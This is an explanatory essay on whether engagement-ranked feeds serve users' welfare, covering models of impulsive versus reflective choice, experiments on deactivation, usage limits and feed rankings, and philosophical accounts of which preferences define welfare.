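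In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) object that users in the model either visit or don't, when real users visit more or less often. They propose learning from the timing of return visits instead. They assume that a session that leaves someone wanting more briefly raises the chance that she comes back, whereas a useful session raises it less in any given hour but for much longer. If so, the timing of returns is enough to estimate separately how much different content appeals to a user's impulses and how useful she finds it. They proved this under certain conditions and tested the method on synthetic data. They left out long-term addiction, in which someone keeps returning however bad her last visit was, though a company would most need the method to work for those users.

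Some companies' methods still rely on session length. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people returned about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of over 20 minutes than after shorter ones, and treats longer sessions as a step towards keeping users. It warns that a lot of shallow browsing can be a misleading signal, and that the link with return visits is only a correlation. Keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, so the correlation doesn't show that lengthening someone's session brings her back sooner, let alone that it benefits her.

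#### Autoplay, breaks and longer menus

A company can also learn from changes to its interface. Autoplay raises p, because the next video starts before System 2 can intervene. If turning it on increases viewing time for celebrity gossip much more than for science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues apply similar reasoning to videos embedded in other sites. People who come across a video there never decided to open the app, so content that gets much of its traffic this way may appeal mainly to System 1.

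*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect of turning autoplay off among 76 regular Netflix users in the United States, half of whom were asked to disable it for 10 to 17 days. Compared with the other half, those who disabled it watched 21 fewer minutes a day, had sessions that were 17 minutes shorter, and took about 24 seconds longer between items.

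Pressing a button takes very little effort. If having to press one was enough to end a session, the next episode was probably worth little more to the viewer than whatever she did instead, which suggests that autoplay extends sessions past the point where System 2 would stop. But in the model, a visit also becomes more worthwhile when p falls, so we might expect people to visit more often, and the researchers found no change in the time between sessions. Two weeks may have been too short to see one. Participants were split on whether autoplay did more harm than good, and before the experiment they had generally felt in control of their viewing.

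Breaks have the opposite effect. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with little value and little moreishness that leaves the user's appetite for more intact. A feed that mixes several kinds of item has the weighted average of their v, q and p. Suppose one item in ten is a break with v = 0, p = 0 and q = 1, and that it takes as long as a video. On Beth's original feed, sessions shorten from 9 items to about 8.1 and her benefit rises from 1 to nearly 1.9. On a feed with p = 0, the same breaks reduce the benefit from 5 to about 4.4, because she would have left when she'd had enough anyway and the breaks only waste her time. Signs that a feed is moreish include people often leaving right after a break and a growing number of users turning on break reminders for themselves.

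Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, argue that breaks need not lose a company business, because continuous use exhausts people's interest and a pause lets it recover. In tests on simulated users built from real datasets, break schedules learned for each user often raised long-term engagement. This gives companies a self-interested reason to offer breaks, though the schedules are designed to maximise the number of interactions rather than users' welfare.

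A longer menu is also more likely to hook System 1. If each thumbnail shown after a video has an independent 20% chance of hooking Nina, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one thumbnail, 67% with five and 89% with ten. A longer menu also gives System 2 better options, so some choice is good for her, but the menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for her. However, a user who knows that she gets drawn in may become pickier when the menu grows, and so watch less but enjoy it more.

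### Where the model is too simple

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that every item comes from the same pool and is independent of the one before. Actual feeds put the most promising items first and respond to what the user does. If Beth lingers on one gossip video and gets three more, p may rise during the session, and the formulas would then underestimate her unwanted time.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that further videos are worth nothing as soon as the session a user wanted is over. Many people would still get something from them. If each unwanted video on Beth's original feed gave her half of what her time was worth elsewhere, her benefit would be 3 instead of 1. In an alternative version of the model, the value of each successive item shrinks gradually. The results are broadly similar, except that session length no longer rises steadily with p but drops at certain points, because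 a user who expects to get stuck decides to leave one item earlier.

The model also assumes that System 2 forecasts remarkably well. System 2 needn't know p or q, but it must know what a visit will be worth on average, so nobody in the model keeps using a platform that makes her worse off overall. Real people could easily misjudge that average. If Beth hadn't noticed that p had risen from 0.82 to 0.85, she would have kept visiting and lost a little each time. Heavy users would then leave late or not at all, and a company that waited for them to leave would do more harm than the model implies.

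Users in the model also do not change with experience, although habits may be a large part of overuse. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who form habits and differ in how strongly habit governs them. When most content was addictive to them, a recommender that maximised engagement led most of these users into compulsive use. Adding a second module that discouraged long sessions made this much rarer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) makes a different change, letting System 2 decide whether to engage and System 1 alone decide for how long.

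Kleinberg and colleagues take System 2's preferences to be what the person really wants, so System 1's enjoyment counts for nothing in itself. That assumption is open to dispute. The arithmetic doesn't depend on it, but calling the result a loss of welfare does.

### Rational users can lose out too

A user can also engage more and benefit less without being impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed in their model is worse for the user than the best feed, then it either is more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second case can occur without System 1. Raghavan's (2022) plain-language summary of the paper gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose one clear video solves her problem and is worth 6 to her. With W = 1, she watches one video and gains 5. If the videos are muddled and worth only 1.3 each,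 she might need ten to reach the same point, for a gain of 3. The muddled videos produce ten times the engagement, even though she chooses sensibly at every step.

When neither cause is present, maximising engagement is fairly safe. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that all available content has an average value within 0.05 of 2, and that the best feed would keep Nina watching for 5 videos. Then picking the most engaging feed leaves her at most about 0.6 worse off, out of a possible 5 or so. However, a company can't tell from session lengths whether its content meets these conditions.

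*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes another way for fully rational users to lose out. On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user chooses whichever she values most among those items and her outside option. Most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, but the platform doesn't know at first which users are which. Recommending two popular items every time maximises engagement, because popular items are good enough for most people to accept, but the platform then never finds out what the minority would have loved.

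Priya's brother reads the whole list before choosing. Suppose a popular film is worth 1.2 to him, an obscure one 4, and an early night 1. If the service offers only popular films, he watches one and gains 0.2 over an early night. If it offers the obscure one too, he watches that instead and gains 3. The service records one film watched in either case.

In the model, a platform that gives enough weight to future visits can fix this problem, doing nearly as well as possible for its users while losing very little engagement. When one of the two items is niche, most users still have a popular item to choose, so few of them leave, and the platform learns who prefers niche items. The size of the gain depends on the tastes assumed in the model. Its users never tire of watching or act against their own preferences, so more self-control would not help Priya's brother, who already picks the best film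 he is offered.

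## What do experiments show about engagement ranking and user welfare?

Beth, Luis and Priya's brother are worse off than their engagement suggests, but their numbers are made up. To measure the gap between engagement and welfare in real people, researchers have paid users to leave a platform and asked how they felt afterwards, had users judge the posts an algorithm picked for them, and occasionally replaced the algorithm. Replacing the algorithm is the most direct test of ranking, but it is also the rarest because outsiders can't normally change a company's feed.

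### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

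People who had left Facebook for a month used it much less afterward than people who had stayed, and put a lower value on having it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of valuing a free service, by how much people would have to be paid to give it up, may overstate what they get from it. People who have never spent a month without Facebook can only guess how well off they would be without it.

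Two of these researchers later led a much larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication. The study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because both groups went through a deactivation, they had less reason to answer the final survey differently just because they were in an experiment.

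That survey asked how often in the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Five extra weeks without Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and five extra weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The average change is roughly equivalent to 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness produce an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations.

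Some groups may have gained more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations without Instagram, while the gains from leaving Facebook were larger among people aged 35 and over. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results need replication.

About a quarter of participants provided usable records of their phone use. In these records, people without Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. People without Instagram had no detectable reduction in total phone time. They moved to TikTok, YouTube, Twitter, web browsers and other apps, several of which also choose posts by predicted engagement. The small effects are therefore weak evidence that engagement ranking is harmless, because moving people between equally harmful feeds would have no effect.

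Deactivation experiments are weak evidence that engagement ranking is harmful, because deactivation removes friends' photos, groups and advertisements along with the ranking. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the Facebook deactivation study completed it. All of them were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, so the study left out the people who would miss it most.

### Time people would not have chosen in advance

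A deactivation study measures the value of the whole platform, whereas the model by Kleinberg and colleagues concerns the part of each session that the user didn't want. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated the size of that part. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

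A randomly chosen group of participants could set a daily limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them on the spot. Setting limits was optional, but 78% chose limits tight enough to cut them off and kept them until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps, a drop of 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests they expected to be tempted to use their phones more than they wanted to.

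Separately, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Daily use fell by 56 minutes. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Social media use therefore seems to be partly habit, since using less now leads people to want less later.

Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that without self-control problems, participants would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in the model, using the apps more today strengthens the habit and increases use on later days. Only the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, and the rest depends on assumptions, such as how fast habits fade. The main assumptions look cautious, since the researchers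 assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and most of the alternatives they tried gave larger estimates.

The amount of use caused by self-control problems varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to these problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the experiment, about 42% of participants said they did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

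The experiment also provides evidence on whether people forecast their own behaviour well, as users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues do. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or 4%, although the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. Predicting time spent is also easier than predicting whether it will be worth it. People correctly predicted that a period of lower use would weaken their habit. But those who learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down reduced their use only slightly before the payments began. This early reduction was 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

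Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among people paid to cut down. It rose by 0.04 among those who could set limits, an increase that could be due to chance. The gains came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. The researchers found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth $50 billion to $300 billion or more a year to Americans. These figures are compatible because people can overuse something and still be better off for having it, as Beth was on her original feed.

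The participants had answered an advertisement, the pandemic had just begun, and short videos were less common than they are now. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so a limit they had to find in a settings menu would probably achieve less. Most importantly, the experiment did not change the feeds, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes, if any, was due to ranking. Some may have been due to messages from friends, boredom or aimless web browsing.

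### When users want everyone to leave

The Netflix engineer proposed testing what people want by whether they would pay for it. American students would pay for TikTok, but many of them would also pay to get rid of it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 students in the summer of 2023. The experiments used a standard procedure with real money, in which stating your true price is the best strategy. Students first named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then named the payment they would need if the researchers had asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate for money too. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate together. The researchers promised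 to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two thirds of the students.

| Average value users put on four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If only they leave | $55 | $47 |
| If they leave after the others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| If everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave the platform. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something.

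The reason is that being off TikTok is worse when everyone else is on it. Let u(1) be the value of using TikTok while others use it, and u(0) the value of not using it while others do, both measured against a world without TikTok. The first row of the table gives u(1) − u(0) = 55 and the last row gives u(1) = −24, so u(0) = −79. The average student in the sample would therefore lose $79 if she stayed off TikTok while others used it, and she reduces that loss to $24 by using it too. This makes it sensible for her to use TikTok and also be willing to pay to have it removed for everyone.

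A user can be caught in this trap without any lapse of self-control, and a limit on her own phone would not free her from it. Users who wished the platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, though some also mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. Students who did not use TikTok wanted it gone even more. The average payment for a campus without TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when they are included, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*.

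Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether students just dislike technology companies, or the sight of other people on their phones, by repeating the experiment with map apps, which people don't use to keep up with one another. Students valued map apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them.

Many students dropped out before the part that involved money. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the students who agreed may have been the ones most tired of the apps. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at about 45%. Their doubt probably didn't produce the result, since students who thought the deactivation was more likely were more in favor of it. But the experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of the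 rest of the platform. A TikTok that showed videos in order of posting might be just as hard to stay away from.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all of these tweets in random order.

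When asked what they wanted to see, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's selections to the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they preferred the newest (by 0.18). The algorithm's selections expressed much more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). After reading them, users thought worse of the other side (0.17) and felt angrier, but also a little happier. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, but that extra time was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least in politics.

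Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets from this pool that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People seem to have objected mainly to insults aimed at their own side. A feed that gives users what they say they want could therefore reinforce views they already hold.

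This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where the feed favoured friends of the user's own race but users' ratings barely did. People may stand by favouring their own party when they stop to think, so that slower choices don't remove the preference. The design of the feed matters too. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the range of views did not narrow. They also had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, and users might have chosen civil posts by their opponents from a larger pool. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and judging twenty tweets in a row is tiring.

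These figures describe Twitter in early 2023, and later work raises a problem with the comparison. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the number of users as 4,965. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people identified with.

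Nature Asia reports that switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views. The likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. A chronological feed therefore reflects earlier recommendations. The newest tweets that Milli and colleagues used as a baseline probably reflected them too, so their audit may understate the algorithm's influence. A change in someone's opinions is not in itself a gain or loss of welfare, so the experiment on X is more useful for learning how to measure a feed's effects than for judging whether users are better off.

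### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta and colleagues trained two recommenders, one to predict people's actual preferences and the other to predict their ideal preferences. For the training data, they asked 898 people to rate 52 posts of news articles. For each article, people gave their actual and ideal preferences and said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The recommenders learned to predict a person's preferences for an article from that person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of other articles.

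In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the posts and then received one recommendation from the other ten. Depending on the group, the recommender for actual preferences, the recommender for ideal preferences, or a random draw chose that post. The two recommenders would often have picked the same post, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their picks would have differed.

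| Average response (ratings out of 7) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

In the first row, participants chose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten, without the option of closing the app. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the ratings would not come only from people who found it appealing beforehand. The benefits were similar whether or not people had chosen the recommended article.

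On a real news app, an article can benefit only those who open it, but a rough calculation suggests that ideal preferences still give the larger average gain in "better off" ratings despite their lower take-up. Let b be the "better off" rating that a person would give to whatever she does if she skips the recommendation. The average gain per recommendation is then 0.52 × (3.20 − b) for actual preferences and 0.40 × (3.91 − b) for ideal ones. The gain is larger for ideal preferences whenever b is above about 0.8, which it always is because the lowest possible rating is 1. With enjoyment ratings instead, the gain is larger for actual preferences unless b is above 5.7. Which recommender is better therefore depends on which rating we use, even after accounting for take-up.

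The difference would probably be smaller in an ordinary news app. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them were far apart. The experiment also involved only one article per person, and someone who is glad to have read one guide to personal finance may not want another the next day.

The result is also partly circular. The researchers trained one recommender on what people would "ideally" want to read and then asked whether the article had made them "better off". Someone who gives respectable answers would favour the finance guide both times. The questions about money and future use are less prone to this bias, but nobody had to pay or come back, and in a pilot study almost half of the participants would have paid nothing.

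### Less hostile feeds for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed people's real feeds. Their browser extension intercepted posts on their way from Facebook, X or Reddit to a participant's computer and sent them to a server that could reorder, remove or add items. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through an American presidential election, and included 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Each person got either the platform's usual ranking or, at random, one of five alternatives:

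- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like.
- A ranker called Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions more typical of the other side.
- Diverse Approval replaced them with posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
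- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. This reverses about two and a half years of change, since the gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. X's own ranking therefore did not maximise even the time these users spent on X, which is relevant to whether companies would lose money by changing their rankings.

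The researchers found no effect on well-being, which they measured by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Participants with an altered feed scored slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, on an index of good and bad experiences on social media.

The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of that decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that people did not follow, and some of these may have displaced posts that people valued. News and challenges to one's assumptions are also often upsetting. The ranker that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a detectable decline in people's experiences.

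The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 3,739 answered the last survey, though people dropped out at similar rates in every group. The experiment also can't show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody. Writers and politicians might then change what they post to suit the new ranking, and this could have larger effects than any browser extension.

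### Why one experiment found a benefit and the other didn't

Readers in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues felt better off, while six months of altered feeds did nothing detectable for anyone's well-being. Both results can be true, because the recommenders had different aims. Khambatta and colleagues tried to give each reader what that reader ideally wanted. Stray and colleagues tried to reduce hostility between political parties, which may be good for a country whether or not a given user wants to see fewer angry posts. A feed that serves a public aim and leaves its users feeling the same as before has not failed at serving their own ideals, since it never tried to. (Other experiments have let users write instructions for their own feeds.)

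The questions also differed. Someone who has just finished an article can say whether it was worth reading, but a single article is unlikely to change how often she wakes up rested. General well-being also depends on health, money, family and other things. Even five extra weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations. Reordering part of a feed on one device would presumably do less, and the researchers could easily have missed a benefit that small.

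A six-month experiment also gives people time to adapt. They can scroll past posts they don't care for, spend more time on their phones, where the old ranking still applies, or grow used to the new feed. Khambatta and colleagues required everyone to read the article and asked about it immediately afterward. Their result is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can find articles people are glad to have read, but not of how those people would feel after six months of such recommendations. An experiment that ranked a live feed by each user's ideals for several months would connect the two studies.

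Nearly all of these findings about welfare rely on self-reports. Random assignment deals with some of the biases in self-reports. People who are cheerful about everything, for example, will be about equally common in each group, so they won't skew the comparison. But random assignment can't correct for bias caused by the treatment itself. People who have given up Facebook know they have, and may expect to feel better, which could affect their answers. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't know which ranking they had, so their answers are less likely to be biased in this way.

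Decisions with consequences, such as setting a limit that will lock your phone or naming a price you may have to pay, are harder to fake. But they are still evidence of what people prefer, and people can be wrong about what will make their lives better. For example, participants in the 2018 experiment valued Facebook less after a month without it.

Even when people answer honestly, different questions about their welfare can give different results. People who reduced their use in the *Digital Addiction* experiment concentrated better but weren't detectably happier. Nina may enjoy the finance guide less than the scandal and still feel better off for having read it. More accurate surveys would measure both feelings more precisely, but someone would still have to decide which one the news app should count.

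## Which of a person's conflicting preferences define their welfare?

Which preferences define a person's welfare depends on what makes a person's life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) sorts the usual answers into three families. Under mental state theories, people are well off if they have the right experiences, such as pleasure. Under preference satisfaction theories, they are well off if they get what they prefer, whether or not it makes them feel satisfied. Under objective list theories, some things, such as health, education and friendship, are good for people whatever they feel or prefer.

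Most defences of recommenders belong to the second family, which leaves open what to do when someone's preferences conflict. Karim, for example, gets home from a warehouse shift at nine in the evening and watches half an hour of light videos, which he enjoys. On Sunday afternoons he tells the video app that he wants documentaries and queues five for the week, but he usually watches only one of them.

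In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed the things an AI system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. By ideal preferences he means what someone would want if rational and informed, so they are reflective preferences, not wishes to be different. An app that followed Karim's instructions would play documentaries every night. One that followed his intentions would play some documentaries, on evenings when he is awake enough to follow them, because that is probably what he meant. Both approaches are sensible when Karim makes a request, but on most evenings he makes none, and a request can itself be a mistake.

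### What he watches

Revealed preference gives conflicting answers about what is better for Karim, as it does for the Quickflix customers. He picks the dog videos, which implies that they are better for him and that the app should show him more, but he also chooses to queue a documentary.

The usual way of testing recommenders hides this conflict. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), most evaluation relies on measures such as click-through rate and precision at k (the share of a system's top k suggestions that suit the user), and treats users' behaviour as the truth about what suits them. Suppose Karim watches nine light videos for every documentary. A system that suggests only light videos would be scored as right 90% of the time, and one that suggests only documentaries 10% of the time. The second would get the lower score even if it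 offered exactly what he wants on reflection.

Khosrowi and Beck object to treating such results as evidence of benefit. They argue that the usual account of recommenders is a claim about welfare, so it needs an explicit theory of which preferences matter. Because most research lacks such a theory, they outline a research programme with other disciplines to develop one.

Philosophers and economists haven't agreed on a theory of welfare, so it would be unfair to expect engineers to have the correct one. Coherence is a more modest demand, which a researcher can meet by saying whether a score is meant to estimate what Karim picks at nine o'clock or what he would pick on reflection, and then checking whether it does.

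Choices could also matter only as evidence of welfare. On what Fumagalli calls the evidential account, preferences are a reliable sign of welfare when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Karim is probably a good judge of what will relax him tonight, but he may be a worse judge of what he'll be glad on Friday that he watched.

### What he would choose if he knew more

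*Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist John Harsanyi, distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which appear in what he does and says, from his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Suppose a man with pneumonia asks for drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for drug A, which works. Harsanyi argues that economists and moral philosophers should measure a person's good by his informed preferences.

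When Karim chooses at nine o'clock, he may think the documentary lasts ninety minutes when it lasts twenty-five, forget that he has liked nearly every documentary he started, or expect to watch two dog videos and end up watching twelve. If knowing these things would change his choice, the dog videos were a mistake by his own standards. If he would still choose them, they are his informed preference for a tired evening. Harsanyi's theory therefore doesn't automatically favour documentaries. Applying it would mean showing the running time and Karim's past ratings beside each title and seeing whether he chooses differently.

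Information helps less when someone knows what he is doing but can't stop. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who has good reasons both to quit and to continue. If the addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, then quitting is his real preference even though he seldom resists the drug. His real preference is to continue if he decides, with equal care, that he would be better off doing so. By this test, Karim's request for documentaries carries more weight if he has thought about it and acted on it, say by asking the app to hide light videos on weeknights.

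Harsanyi also disregards preferences that people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. A stated wish for documentaries is an obvious candidate. Karim may have typed it out of guilt about how he spends his evenings, or because his brother-in-law is always talking about documentaries. Or he may sincerely want to know more history, but not want to start on a Monday after ten hours of lifting boxes. The wish is doubtful only in the first two cases, but he would type the same words in all three. Harsanyi's theory offers no procedure for identifying spurious preferences from survey answers.

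A company may be wrong to serve some preferences, even genuine and informed ones. Fumagalli notes that Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Some users, for example, might want to see their political opponents insulted even after careful reflection. Other theorists reply that excluding such preferences confuses what is good for a person with what is morally good, and it seems better for a recommender to keep the two separate. A platform may have good reasons to hide the insults, but it shouldn't claim that it hides them to benefit the users who wanted them.

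### What he wants to want

Karim may know that he would enjoy the dogs more, and wish he were different. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called wants about one's own wants second-order desires. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) uses the idea to explain being true to oneself, which requires acting on desires one endorses on reflection. Frankfurt's main example of failure is an addict who wants the drug but doesn't want to want it. Brown adds a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

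A recommender that served second-order desires would show Karim more documentaries for as long as he endorsed wanting them. Brown argues that present systems can't do this because they learn mainly from behaviour. Suppose someone skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time and would have preferred the one he skipped, or something else. He may have been watching in disgust, or not watching because his wife had started talking to him. The app records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders set people against their own second-order desires by design, and that a system built to respect those desires would almost certainly have to ask people what they want.

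This is convincing for viewing time, but less so for behaviour in general, because Karim's queue is also behaviour and reveals something about what he would like to want. Queueing a film is closer to a deliberate statement than glancing at one, though, so the example supports Brown's broader complaint about systems that rely on actions people haven't thought about.

Asking people about their second-order desires is also difficult, because people partly create these desires by thinking about them. The lawyer might not notice her frustration until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Recommendations can have the same effect. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices how much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people and starts to think about a side of himself that he had let fade. He assumes the feed reflects his own behaviour, but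 the system may be responding only to the neighbourhood he lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions, so that people don't base their view of themselves on a recommender's wrong guess.

A desire also doesn't become someone's own just because it is about another desire. The lawyer could wish that she loved the law because her parents do. Karim could likewise want to want documentaries out of guilt. Brown answers that people need self-understanding as well as second-order desires. That is reasonable, but it means that an app can't treat the higher desire as final.

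### Choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the search for a true preference altogether. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), they define welfare directly in terms of choice and try to keep only the guidance that a person's choices give consistently. They describe each choice by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the outcome is, such as the order of a list or the moment of choosing. Their central definition is:

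x is unambiguously chosen over y if, in every situation (X, d) where both are available, the person never chooses y.

Suppose Karim makes these choices about what to watch on Monday evening:

| When he chooses | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday afternoon | Documentary, dog video, shopping channel | Documentary |
| Monday at nine | Documentary, dog video, shopping channel | Dog video |
| Either time | Documentary, shopping channel | Documentary |
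| Either time | Dog video, shopping channel | Dog video |

The documentary and the dog video are unambiguously better for Karim than the shopping channel, but neither is unambiguously better than the other. An app following this rule would rank the shopping channel last but couldn't use the rule to order the other two. Bernheim and Rangel prove under weak assumptions that such comparisons never run in a circle, so a series of improvements to Karim's evening can't lead back to where it started. They also prove that no other rule that always respects people's choices gives more guidance.

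This result suggests that the app could usefully look for options Karim would choose on both days. If he would choose a short, funny film about the history of dog breeding over both alternatives on both Sunday and Monday, it is better for him than either. When his choices at each time follow a consistent ranking and the same options are available both times, the rule amounts to treating Sunday's Karim and Monday's Karim as two people and making only the changes that both would welcome.

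#### Is tiredness part of the choice?

Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person experiences, not as an irrelevant feature of the setting. Tiredness seems similar. Watching a documentary while exhausted is a different experience from watching it while rested, so Karim isn't being inconsistent if he watches documentaries on Sundays and dog videos on Mondays. The choices in the table do conflict, because both are for Monday evening.

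Such conflicts can arise because people's state when choosing affects what they pick for a later time, when their state may be different. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a study in which office workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. This counts against both of Karim's choices, because he may give his tiredness too much weight on Monday and, feeling fresh on Sunday, may fail to imagine how tired he'll be.

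#### Which choices to discard

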